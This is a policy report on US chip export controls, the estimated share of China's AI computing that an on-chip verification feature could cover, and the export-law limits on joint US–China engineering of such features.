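# Semiconductor export controls and the joint development of on-chip AI verification by the United States and China

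## On-chip verification, export controls and the two questions they raise

On-chip verification means checking claims about artificial intelligence through security features built into the chips that run it. These features would let a chip's owner prove where the chip is or how much computing it has done, for example, without asking others to take the owner's word. One proposed use is verifying an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China. But American companies design most of the leading chips, and since 2022 the US government has used export controls to keep the best of them out of China. This makes it unclear whether the two countries could develop such features together, or whether China would trust them.

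Suppose the two governments agree to limit large training runs, the long computations in which AI models learn from data. The limit would probably be a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations that no single run may exceed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, above which developers take on extra duties. Each government would then want proof of what the other's chips are doing, but neither would want to show the other its models, data or code.

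Without a way to prove compliance, the United States and China may not reach a deal. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats his answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, an old diplomatic problem in which a deal that is good for both sides can fail because neither can tell whether the other is complying. Here, the host state is the one where the chips run, and the verifying state is the one that wants proof about them. Under a mutual agreement, each country is both.

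### Why inspectors are not enough

The chips at issue are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series, which are specialised for training and running AI models. A frontier project needs a great many of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI work as large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end accelerators for several months. That many chips need buildings and a lot of electricity, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives these among its reasons for attaching verification to computing hardware rather than to data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. It also mentions the drawback that hardware is contested, because states can withhold it from each other and some already do so through export controls.

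Inspectors could visit data centres, as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visit nuclear plants, but they would lack the physical evidence that nuclear inspectors rely on. Nuclear inspectors can test the material itself, because weapons need uranium enriched to a much higher level than power stations do. Computation leaves no physical trace, so an accelerator used for a forbidden training run in March looks the same in April as one used for weather forecasts. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse add that it would be hard to decide how often to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can set the frequency of their visits by a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one weapon, but nobody can yet predict AI progress well enough to calculate an equivalent.

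Instruments outside the chips help somewhat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, but may miss smaller ones. Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing. A power meter shows that the chips are busy, but a climate simulation can keep them just as busy as AI training. Classifiers that combine power readings with network traffic and other signals have recognised training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but Ansari found no systematic test against an operator who disguises the work.

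*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents monitoring from outside as more promising. Large training runs need unusually fast connections between chips, and verifiers could study sample workloads from a data centre to learn what its innocent activity looks like. But the host state would have to supply the samples, and it is the party with a reason to make them misleading.

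Inspectors could go further and read the chips' memory during a run, which would answer the question but also reveal the model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts human inspectors, who may remember whatever they see, with a program that both sides can examine in advance to make sure it reports only the agreed result.

### What a chip could prove about itself

On-chip verification would run such checks on the accelerator itself. It relies on attestation, in which the chip uses an internal key to sign a statement of its identity and the software it is running. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip and that nobody has altered the statement.

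The root of trust is the keys and minimal hardware on which all the chip's other security claims depend. In Nvidia's H100, it starts from keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. If an outsider has copied those keys or the owner can access them, an attestation from the chip proves nothing.

Four kinds of fact matter for an agreement like the one above: a chip's identity, its location, the amount of computation it has done and the software it has run. These facts depend on each other. A training run on *n* accelerators, each performing *r* operations a second for *t* seconds, takes *n* × *r* × *t* operations. A counter inside each accelerator could record that chip's share, *r* × *t*. Adding up the shares gives the size of the run only if every participating chip is included, so the verifying state needs to know which chips there are and where they are. It also needs a record of the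 software to tell which operations belonged to the same run. Otherwise, the host state could present one forbidden run as several small ones.

Some of the hardware for on-chip verification already exists. The H100 counts its own operations, but its designers meant the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore rates them the weakest of three approaches to metering if the chip's owner is hostile. For location, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes physical inspection, which could start immediately but requires access to the data centres, and remote attestation by the chip. For software, Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, which are signed records showing that a particular model came from particular code and data.

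Verification need not expose the chips' detailed records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the records of many chips inside secure hardware. The verifying state would learn that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, but not the actual figure.

Certificates can show that a declared training run happened as declared and that a declared data centre ran no other large workload. Better engineering would not enable them to reveal a warehouse of accelerators that the host state never declared, because those accelerators send no certificates to anyone. As an on-chip remedy, Baker and colleagues consider an accelerator that blocks prohibited work. Such a chip would enforce the agreement as well as verify it, which creates risks of abuse that a record does not. Most drafters keep human inspectors for this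 and other reasons. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification.

### How far the technology has come

No treaty-grade on-chip system is in use. The closest existing technology is confidential computing, a commercial feature of recent Nvidia accelerators that lets several parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have shown in a pilot that it can support tests of an AI model without either side revealing its secrets. Harack thinks it is good enough for commercial work but is not confident it would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 specialists, similarly conclude that the security features of current and next-generation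 accelerators are unlikely to be robust.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that cloud billing records, physical inspection and export controls are available now, but the mechanisms a treaty would need most, tamper-resistant metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still require research. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from the agreements and reach much the same conclusion. They judge that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They are less confident about new on-chip features than about separate verification devices, because accelerators are among the most complex objects made and their designers guard the details closely.

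The experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief disagreed about the time and money needed, with views ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to impossible. Part of that spread must come from which opponent each expert had in mind. A feature that stops a smuggler with a rented warehouse is a much smaller project than one that stops a state that has its own chip laboratories and can hold the chips for years.

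### What the export controls are for

The US Department of Commerce imposed controls on the export of AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. The controls are meant to limit China's access to American AI technology, because of concern that advanced AI could be used for military purposes, cyberattacks, biological weapons or mass surveillance. They apply to AI chips above set performance levels, and related rules cover chipmaking machines. The 2023 revision addressed perceived shortcomings and extended the export licence requirement to dozens of other countries that the US government suspected of diverting chips to China, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The administration tightened the controls again in November 2026, in the week of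 President Trump's visit to China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

Officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds an AI chip once it has left the country. In one case that CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because it has to include undetected smuggling, but it explains why enforcement officials want chips that can report their location.

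The idea of governing AI through its chips developed alongside these controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department invited proposals for hardware that would limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the restrictions. Three months later, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" for secure features, built into chips or associated hardware, that verify or restrict what the chips do. It described export enforcement as an especially promising near-term application and listed international agreements among the later ones. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

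That report recommended diplomatic talks with allies in the chip supply chain, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and suggested cooperating on AI governance with the United Kingdom and the European Union. It cited China as an example of an adversarial environment in which the features would first need a great deal of testing. These choices were natural for a paper about American export policy, but they mean that one of the founding proposals treated the most important counterparty to any AI treaty as the attacker.

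Petrie and colleagues later turned the sequence into a development path. Export controls and demand for better protection of AI models would pay for secure hardware, which could then be used for international governance. The engineering case for this is good, because treaty negotiators are unlikely to finance a new generation of accelerators. The plan could still fail politically when the hardware moves from its first uses to international governance.

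### The same feature in two roles

An accelerator that can prove its location could be used for enforcement or for treaty verification, and its signed message could be identical in each case. In enforcement, one state checks that its exported chips have not been diverted. For example, the US government, or the manufacturer on its behalf, checks whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still there. In treaty verification, states check each other under agreed rules. The United States confirms that the accelerators declared at a Chinese site are there, and China does the same for an American site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions that location reports could support both better-targeted export controls and international cooperation to keep advanced hardware from terrorist groups and rogue states.

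Most of what surrounds the message would differ between export enforcement and treaty verification. Enforcement needs to cover only controlled American chips, while leaving Huawei's accelerators out of a treaty would defeat much of its purpose. An exporting state can choose the design and hold the keys itself, but a treaty partner will ask to examine the design and will want a say over the keys. Enforcement also aims to keep restricted accelerators out of China, whereas verification of a treaty with China starts with accelerators that are already there and may stay.

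Export controls and verification are compatible in principle. Three of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include export controls on AI chips, and two of those also include on-chip verification. In the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the controls keep chips within the agreement's reach. Current American controls, by contrast, restrict exports to China, which would have to join the agreement. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which account for much of the difficulty for the United States and China.

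Two questions follow. Could the United States develop on-chip verification with China, or could China trust it, while the export controls remain? And have proposals to track chips for export enforcement, such as the Chip Security Act now before Congress, made it harder to offer similar mechanisms as treaty tools?

The obstacle has four parts: supply, law, trust and political framing. A verification feature in American accelerators can report only on the accelerators that carry it, and the controls limit how many of those China may buy. Joint design work means sharing technology, and US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Trust is difficult because a security feature that one side controls might contain a backdoor (hidden access the chip's owner has not agreed to) or a kill switch (a way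 for someone other than the owner to disable the chip remotely). Political framing matters because Chinese officials who first meet location verification as an American measure against smuggling into China may find it hard to accept as a neutral instrument later, even if the design has changed.

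## How much Chinese computing an American-built feature could reach

American chips, including smuggled ones, provide a little over half of the AI computing in China, according to 2026 estimates, and Chinese accelerators provide the rest. A verification feature built into the American chips would cover much less than half of China's AI computing, perhaps 15%, because some of the chips are too old to support it and the holders of smuggled chips have good reasons not to switch it on.

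### How the controls sort chips

US export rules classify AI chips under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090. The main test is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

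The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, set the thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could sell several small chips that together did the work of one restricted chip.

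Both tiers need a licence for export to China. Since November 2023 they have also needed one for export to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere else, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by taking delivery in Malaysia. Exporters became unsure whether this requirement still applied after the government dropped a later rule that had incorporated it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it did.

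### What China could buy

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside the limits. The first controls, in October 2022, restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800. The 2023 thresholds covered both. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic performance, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes it as arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

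Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when the US government stopped the sales by requiring a licence. It reversed this in July, but China then restricted H20 imports, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Chinese regulators had already raised concerns about the chip's security.

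On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese companies in return for 25% of the revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which opposed the decision, wrote in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) that the H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

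*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions attached to the licences. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Chips made in Taiwan must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect its 25% as a tariff. The paper cites an estimate that these terms would still let China buy just under a million H200s.

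China was slow to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Beijing reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio, and cautioned companies against buying foreign chips they did not strictly need. By May 2026 the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trump attributed this to China's wish to develop its own chips. The Fudan article partly blames the American conditions, especially the required stop for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering.

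Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that deliveries eventually began, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter. All were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. On November 17, 2026, the company told analysts that it was no longer shipping them, and it left such sales out of its forecast. At $25,000 each, a typical price in the H100 smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, or 13% of the 750,000 that Washington had reportedly approved.

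A verification feature that needs new hardware therefore cannot legally enter China at present. Washington would have to license the chips and Beijing would have to allow their import. Chips already in China could gain a feature only through a software or firmware update.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology firms.

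Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies. That is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. The requirement applies worldwide, and linked data centres count as one. Operators already above that threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying customers that have American headquarters.

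Within China's computing, an American feature could probably most easily reach the chips that Chinese companies rent. Many are recent models, and their operators need US licences to buy more. But if the new rule works, Chinese companies will lose much of this capacity. Tang and Tran warned early in 2026 that tighter cloud rules could lead Chinese customers to buy hardware instead, including through smugglers. If they shifted to smuggled or domestic chips, the feature would reach less of China's computing.

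### How much computing China has

One chip can be many times as fast as another, which makes simple chip counts misleading. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. By this measure, China's 1.5 million H20s amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents.

| Source of computing | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
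|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled American chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chinese accelerators | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI and the other three come from ChinaTalk. They mostly describe the situation at the end of 2025, so they exclude the H200s delivered in 2026. ChinaTalk's own smuggling estimate is lower, at 452,000, which makes its total 2.8 million. A companion article separately reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing Chinese AI models would need. This agreement gives the total some support, although ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

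Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege smugglers diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the trade comes to light. Its second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handles. The two results, 530,000 and 700,000, are close given how little anyone can observe, and Epoch AI combined them into its estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 466,000 actual chips, similar to the 450,000 mentioned earlier. The H100-equivalent total is higher because many of the chips are Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

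The rented share is the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say. It also doubts that Chinese developers can use distant data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. This objection seems weak, since the heavy communication in a training run is between chips inside the data centre.

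Koopmanschap and Barten give a much lower figure for China. Citing Epoch AI, they write that 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are attributed to China. This cannot be a count of chips, because the H20s alone would exceed it. The figure is almost certainly computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the unit used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, whose "China" category covers Huawei's Ascend chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with export controls. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the official Nvidia stock at 400,000 H100-equivalents, and adding ChinaTalk's figures of 22,000 for AMD and 701,000 for Huawei gives 1.12 million.

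The figure of 1.12 million therefore leaves out smuggled chips, rented capacity and every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. It would put China's share of the world total at 5.5%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives about 10%, using a different method based on customs records and domestic production. An agreement that used the lower figure as its baseline would leave out most of the computing that Chinese companies can use.

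### A worked example

The share of China's computing that an American feature could verify is the product of three fractions:

coverage = share of computing on American chips × share of those that support the feature × share of those whose owners switch it on

The example below leaves out rented capacity at first, because Malaysia, not China, is the host state for a data centre in Malaysia. The other three sources total 2.02 million H100-equivalents inside China, and American chips account for 55% of that total.

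Nvidia already has software that reports a chip's location, but Tang and Tran say it appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips. The United States has never licensed those chips for China, so the only ones there that could run the software are smuggled. If half of the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, they would amount to 350,000 H100-equivalents, or 31% of the American total. Their owners are the people least likely to run location software, so coverage would be about zero.

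Now suppose that Nvidia issued an update that brought a verification feature to Hopper chips as well. This is the central case, and it rests on four assumptions:

- Among legally bought chips, the H800 and H20 support the feature (340,000 H100-equivalents), but the older A100 and A800 and all AMD chips do not.
- All smuggled chips are Hoppers or Blackwells, which is nearly true, and support it.
- An agreement leads the owners of 90% of the supported legal computing to switch it on.
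- No holder of smuggled chips does so.

One million H100-equivalents would then support the feature, and owners would switch it on for 306,000 of them. Coverage would be 55% × 89% × 31%, or 15%. Each of the other cases in the table changes one assumption.

| Case | On American chips | Supports the feature | Switched on | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips only | 55% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
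| Central case: Hopper chips gain the feature | 55% | 89% | 31% | 15% |
| Central case, with Chinese chips doubled | 38% | 89% | 31% | 10% |
| Central case, with half the smuggled computing taking part | 55% | 89% | 64% | 31% |
| Central case, with 750,000 H200s delivered | 67% | 94% | 56% | 35% |
| Central case, with rented capacity added | 70% | 94% | 61% | 40% |

The last two cases assume that all the added chips are American and support the feature, and that their participation rate is 90%, the same as for other legal chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same arithmetic performance.

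Coverage depends heavily on how many domestic chips China has. It is 15% in the central case, but would be 27% if China had no domestic chips and 10% if it had twice as many. The uncertainty about smuggling matters about as much. Across Epoch AI's full range of smuggling estimates, coverage runs from 19% down to 10%, with everything else unchanged.

The percentage of computing covered by verification can rise even as the uncovered amount grows. Delivering all 750,000 H200s would more than double coverage, to 35%, but uncovered computing would also rise slightly, from 1.72 million H100-equivalents to 1.79 million, because some owners of the new chips would not take part. The uncovered amount matters more for an agreement that limits training runs, because a state could break the limit with a single large enough group of unverified chips.

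### Smuggled chips and the amnesty problem

Bringing in half of the smuggled computing would double coverage without adding any chips, but its holders gain nothing from declaring it. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so declaring them would not resolve any legal problem there. It would create one abroad, because a verification feature reports the chip's unique identity. American investigators could compare that identity with sales records, find the company that first bought the chip and trace later sales from there. Prosecutors have already charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. A Chinese company that declared its smuggled chips could expose its supplier and lose its chance of buying licensed ones.

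Some holders have more reason to conceal their chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese institutions, most of which had ties to the government and the defence industry. Declarations from such buyers would reveal how much computing they have and where they keep it. If Beijing wanted to keep some capacity out of an agreement, chips that appear in no official Chinese purchase record would be a convenient first choice.

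An amnesty might change these incentives, but Washington would need to agree not to prosecute or blacklist holders over the chips they declared. It would probably also have to protect their suppliers, or at least keep the declared identities from export investigators, because companies that still depended on those suppliers would otherwise not declare their chips. Holders would also want to keep using the chips, with some assurance that nobody could disable them remotely. An international body could reduce the risk by holding the identities and giving Washington only the totals.

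Nvidia would need a legal exemption to help, because the feature would reach old chips through an update, and US export rules prohibit companies from servicing goods they know were exported illegally. Without that exemption, an amnesty could produce a list of smuggled chips but no way to verify what they do.

The amnesty would also need a cut-off date. If the amnesty covered every chip in China on the day the agreement took effect, smugglers would have a reason to bring in as many as possible beforehand. An earlier date would avoid this but require proof of when each chip arrived, and a manufacturing record shows only the earliest date it could have arrived. American politicians would also object that the amnesty would legalise about a third of the computing in China, which its buyers had evaded US controls to get.

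Without an amnesty, the verifying state would have to find the chips itself. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to be declared at the start of an agreement, with detection used to find the rest. They conclude that detection would be the first part of enforcement to fail as the facilities worth finding got smaller. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold about 15% of the world's frontier AI computing, although it looked only for large ones that public sources could confirm.

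### China's own accelerators

Even if every owner of an American chip in China took part, the feature would not cover the 45% of the country's computing that runs on Chinese accelerators. Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of that capacity. The rest comes mainly from nine smaller makers, the largest of which are Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on rated performance.

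The ratings may overstate the performance of Chinese chips, since outsiders have little evidence of how well they work in practice. If the chips delivered half their specified performance, coverage in the central case would be 19% instead of 15%. Chinese output is also small by world standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, to hold Huawei back until about 2028. But Nvidia has stopped shipping to China, so Huawei could dominate that market without matching Nvidia's world output.

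China could use domestic chips to break an agreement even if they provided less than half of its computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI believes are all Ascend chips. If so, a feature in American chips would record none of the site's computing. If each equivalent sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, the site could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in less than four days. At a quarter of that speed, it would take about two weeks.

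Some of the technology for a Chinese equivalent exists, at least in research. In 2024, Huawei researchers described Ascend-CC, a confidential-computing design for Ascend accelerators that encrypts models and data and attests to the task the chip is running. The design does not show which Ascend chips already in data centres could produce an attestation, or whether a foreign government could check it. The coverage figures above therefore assume that no Chinese chip can be verified, which may be too pessimistic. A working feature in Huawei's chips alone could cover up to 35% of the computing inside China, more than twice as much as the American feature in the central case.

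## What export law lets American and Chinese engineers do together

A verification feature that covered most of China's computing would have to work in Huawei's accelerators as well as Nvidia's, so engineers from both countries would need to cooperate on it. If they work in public, they can probably write a verification protocol or open-source firmware together without a licence. Testing hardware in China usually requires a licence, and the US government would almost certainly refuse permission to send a Chinese partner the internal design of an advanced accelerator.

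### Why verification looks suitable for cooperation

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) attributes this to two conditions: both sides wanted to prevent accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

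Bucknall and colleagues assess possible joint research on AI safety for four risks: that it would advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help one rival catch up with the other, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give a participant an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They compare verification, shared protocols, research infrastructure and the evaluation of AI models, and conclude that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification and protocols. Verification mostly confirms a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing a training run used, so research on it teaches participants little about building stronger models. Evaluation is riskier because a technique that draws out a model's full abilities in a test can also improve the model in use.

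This conclusion holds only partly for chip hardware. A counter that records operations does not make an AI model more capable. But Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that developing hardware mechanisms could require deep knowledge of existing chips, and that a partner could insert a "verification backdoor" to fake compliance. They suggest developing the technology openly and rewarding people who find flaws. They also note that some proposed devices would work without details of the accelerator.

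An engineer adding a tamper-resistant counter to an H200 would have to learn how instructions and data reach the chip's arithmetic units. Chinese chipmakers trail Nvidia, so they would gain more than Nvidia from sharing such knowledge. The case for cooperation is therefore strong for protocols and separate devices, but much weaker for features deep inside a leading accelerator. US export law makes roughly the same distinction.

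### Controls on knowledge as well as chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) Export Administration Regulations apply to physical products, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, make or use a product. According to BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations cover everything in the United States, American products anywhere in the world and many foreign products made with American technology.

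BIS is more willing to license the sale of advanced chips to China than the transfer of the technology behind them. Under eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the official online text of the main rule on advanced chips, the case-by-case review that allows H200 sales to China covers only hardware. Applications to export the technology for developing or producing the same chips face a presumption of denial. An American company could therefore get a licence to sell a Chinese laboratory an H200, but would probably be refused one to explain how Nvidia designed it.

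Export law may leave engineers free to share some designs for security features. The regulations control technology "required" for a listed chip, which they define as technology peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. A signing key or an operation counter does not make a chip faster, so an exporter could argue that the design of such a feature falls outside the strictest control. The exporter would be wise to ask BIS for a written opinion first, because drawings of a security feature are likely to reveal something about the circuits around it.

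A conversation inside the United States can be a deemed export, which generally counts as an export to the foreign national's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists exceptions for US permanent residents and for "protected individuals", including refugees.

The main controls on advanced chips, however, do not apply to deemed exports. As the rule stood in June 2026, Nvidia could discuss an H200's design with a Chinese employee in California without a licence under those controls. This would not help a joint project much, because sending the same information to a laboratory in Beijing would be an ordinary export. Even within the United States, a separate control on technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, covers deemed exports to Chinese nationals.

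### Published research and shared standards

The regulations don't cover published information, so anyone may receive it, including Huawei. Posting a design on a public website or presenting it at an open conference counts as publication. Researchers may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors if they intend to make the information public.

A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The exclusion applies to what the researchers produce, but not to controlled information they receive for the work. For example, an American and a Chinese university could jointly publish a new way to meter computation, but Nvidia could not use the exclusion to send them confidential H200 documents for the project.

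This exclusion is hard to apply to security research. Suppose a joint team finds a way to extract the keys from a chip. It would normally tell the manufacturer and delay publication until there was a fix. A short delay before a planned publication probably preserves the exclusion, but a decision to keep the finding secret would make it subject to the regulations again. The two governments might want to keep it secret if accelerators in both countries had the flaw.

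Export law on standards changed after a mistake in how the United States restricted Huawei. In May 2019, BIS put the company on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology. The listing covered every item under the regulations, however ordinary, and left American companies unsure what they could say at technical meetings that Huawei attended. The IEEE, a large engineering association, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, but reversed this within days after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

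BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) reports that American firms then stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, which began to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet. BIS issued exemptions in stages, but one organisation still warned that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. BIS eventually decided that losing influence over standards was a greater security risk than releasing low-level technology.

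Since July 2024, the regulations have not covered certain information released for work on a standard that is public or that the participants intend to publish. This exclusion applies only to approved kinds of information, mainly technology that BIS does not list or controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, and some cryptographic technology. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the change, while the Technology Trade Regulation Alliance considered the approved kinds too narrow.

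The cryptographic part of the exclusion is the most useful for verification. American and Huawei engineers could join the same working group and agree on what an attestation contains, how the chip signs it and how a laboratory should test it. The exclusion would not let them exchange designs for the circuits that produce the attestation, because it does not cover technology for advanced chips.

### Partners and people

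The Entity List also includes organisations that might otherwise be natural research partners. BIS added the chipmaker Cambricon and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology in December 2022, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. Americans may still meet their staff, write papers with them and give them published work. But Americans may need a licence to send them unpublished technology that could go to another Chinese laboratory without one.

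A partner's eligibility can change quickly. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the extension in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension only until January 10, 2027. If the suspension lapses then, a joint project with such a company could begin without a licence in December 2026 and need one a few weeks later.

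Other rules apply to American citizens, permanent residents and companies even when the work involves no American technology. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* prohibits them from supporting Chinese military-intelligence organisations without a licence, including through any service they know may help. They also need a licence to deliver or service chipmaking items at a Chinese company's plant that produces advanced chips. This second licence requirement does not cover published information, fundamental research, or individuals who work for a company based in the United States or certain allied countries.

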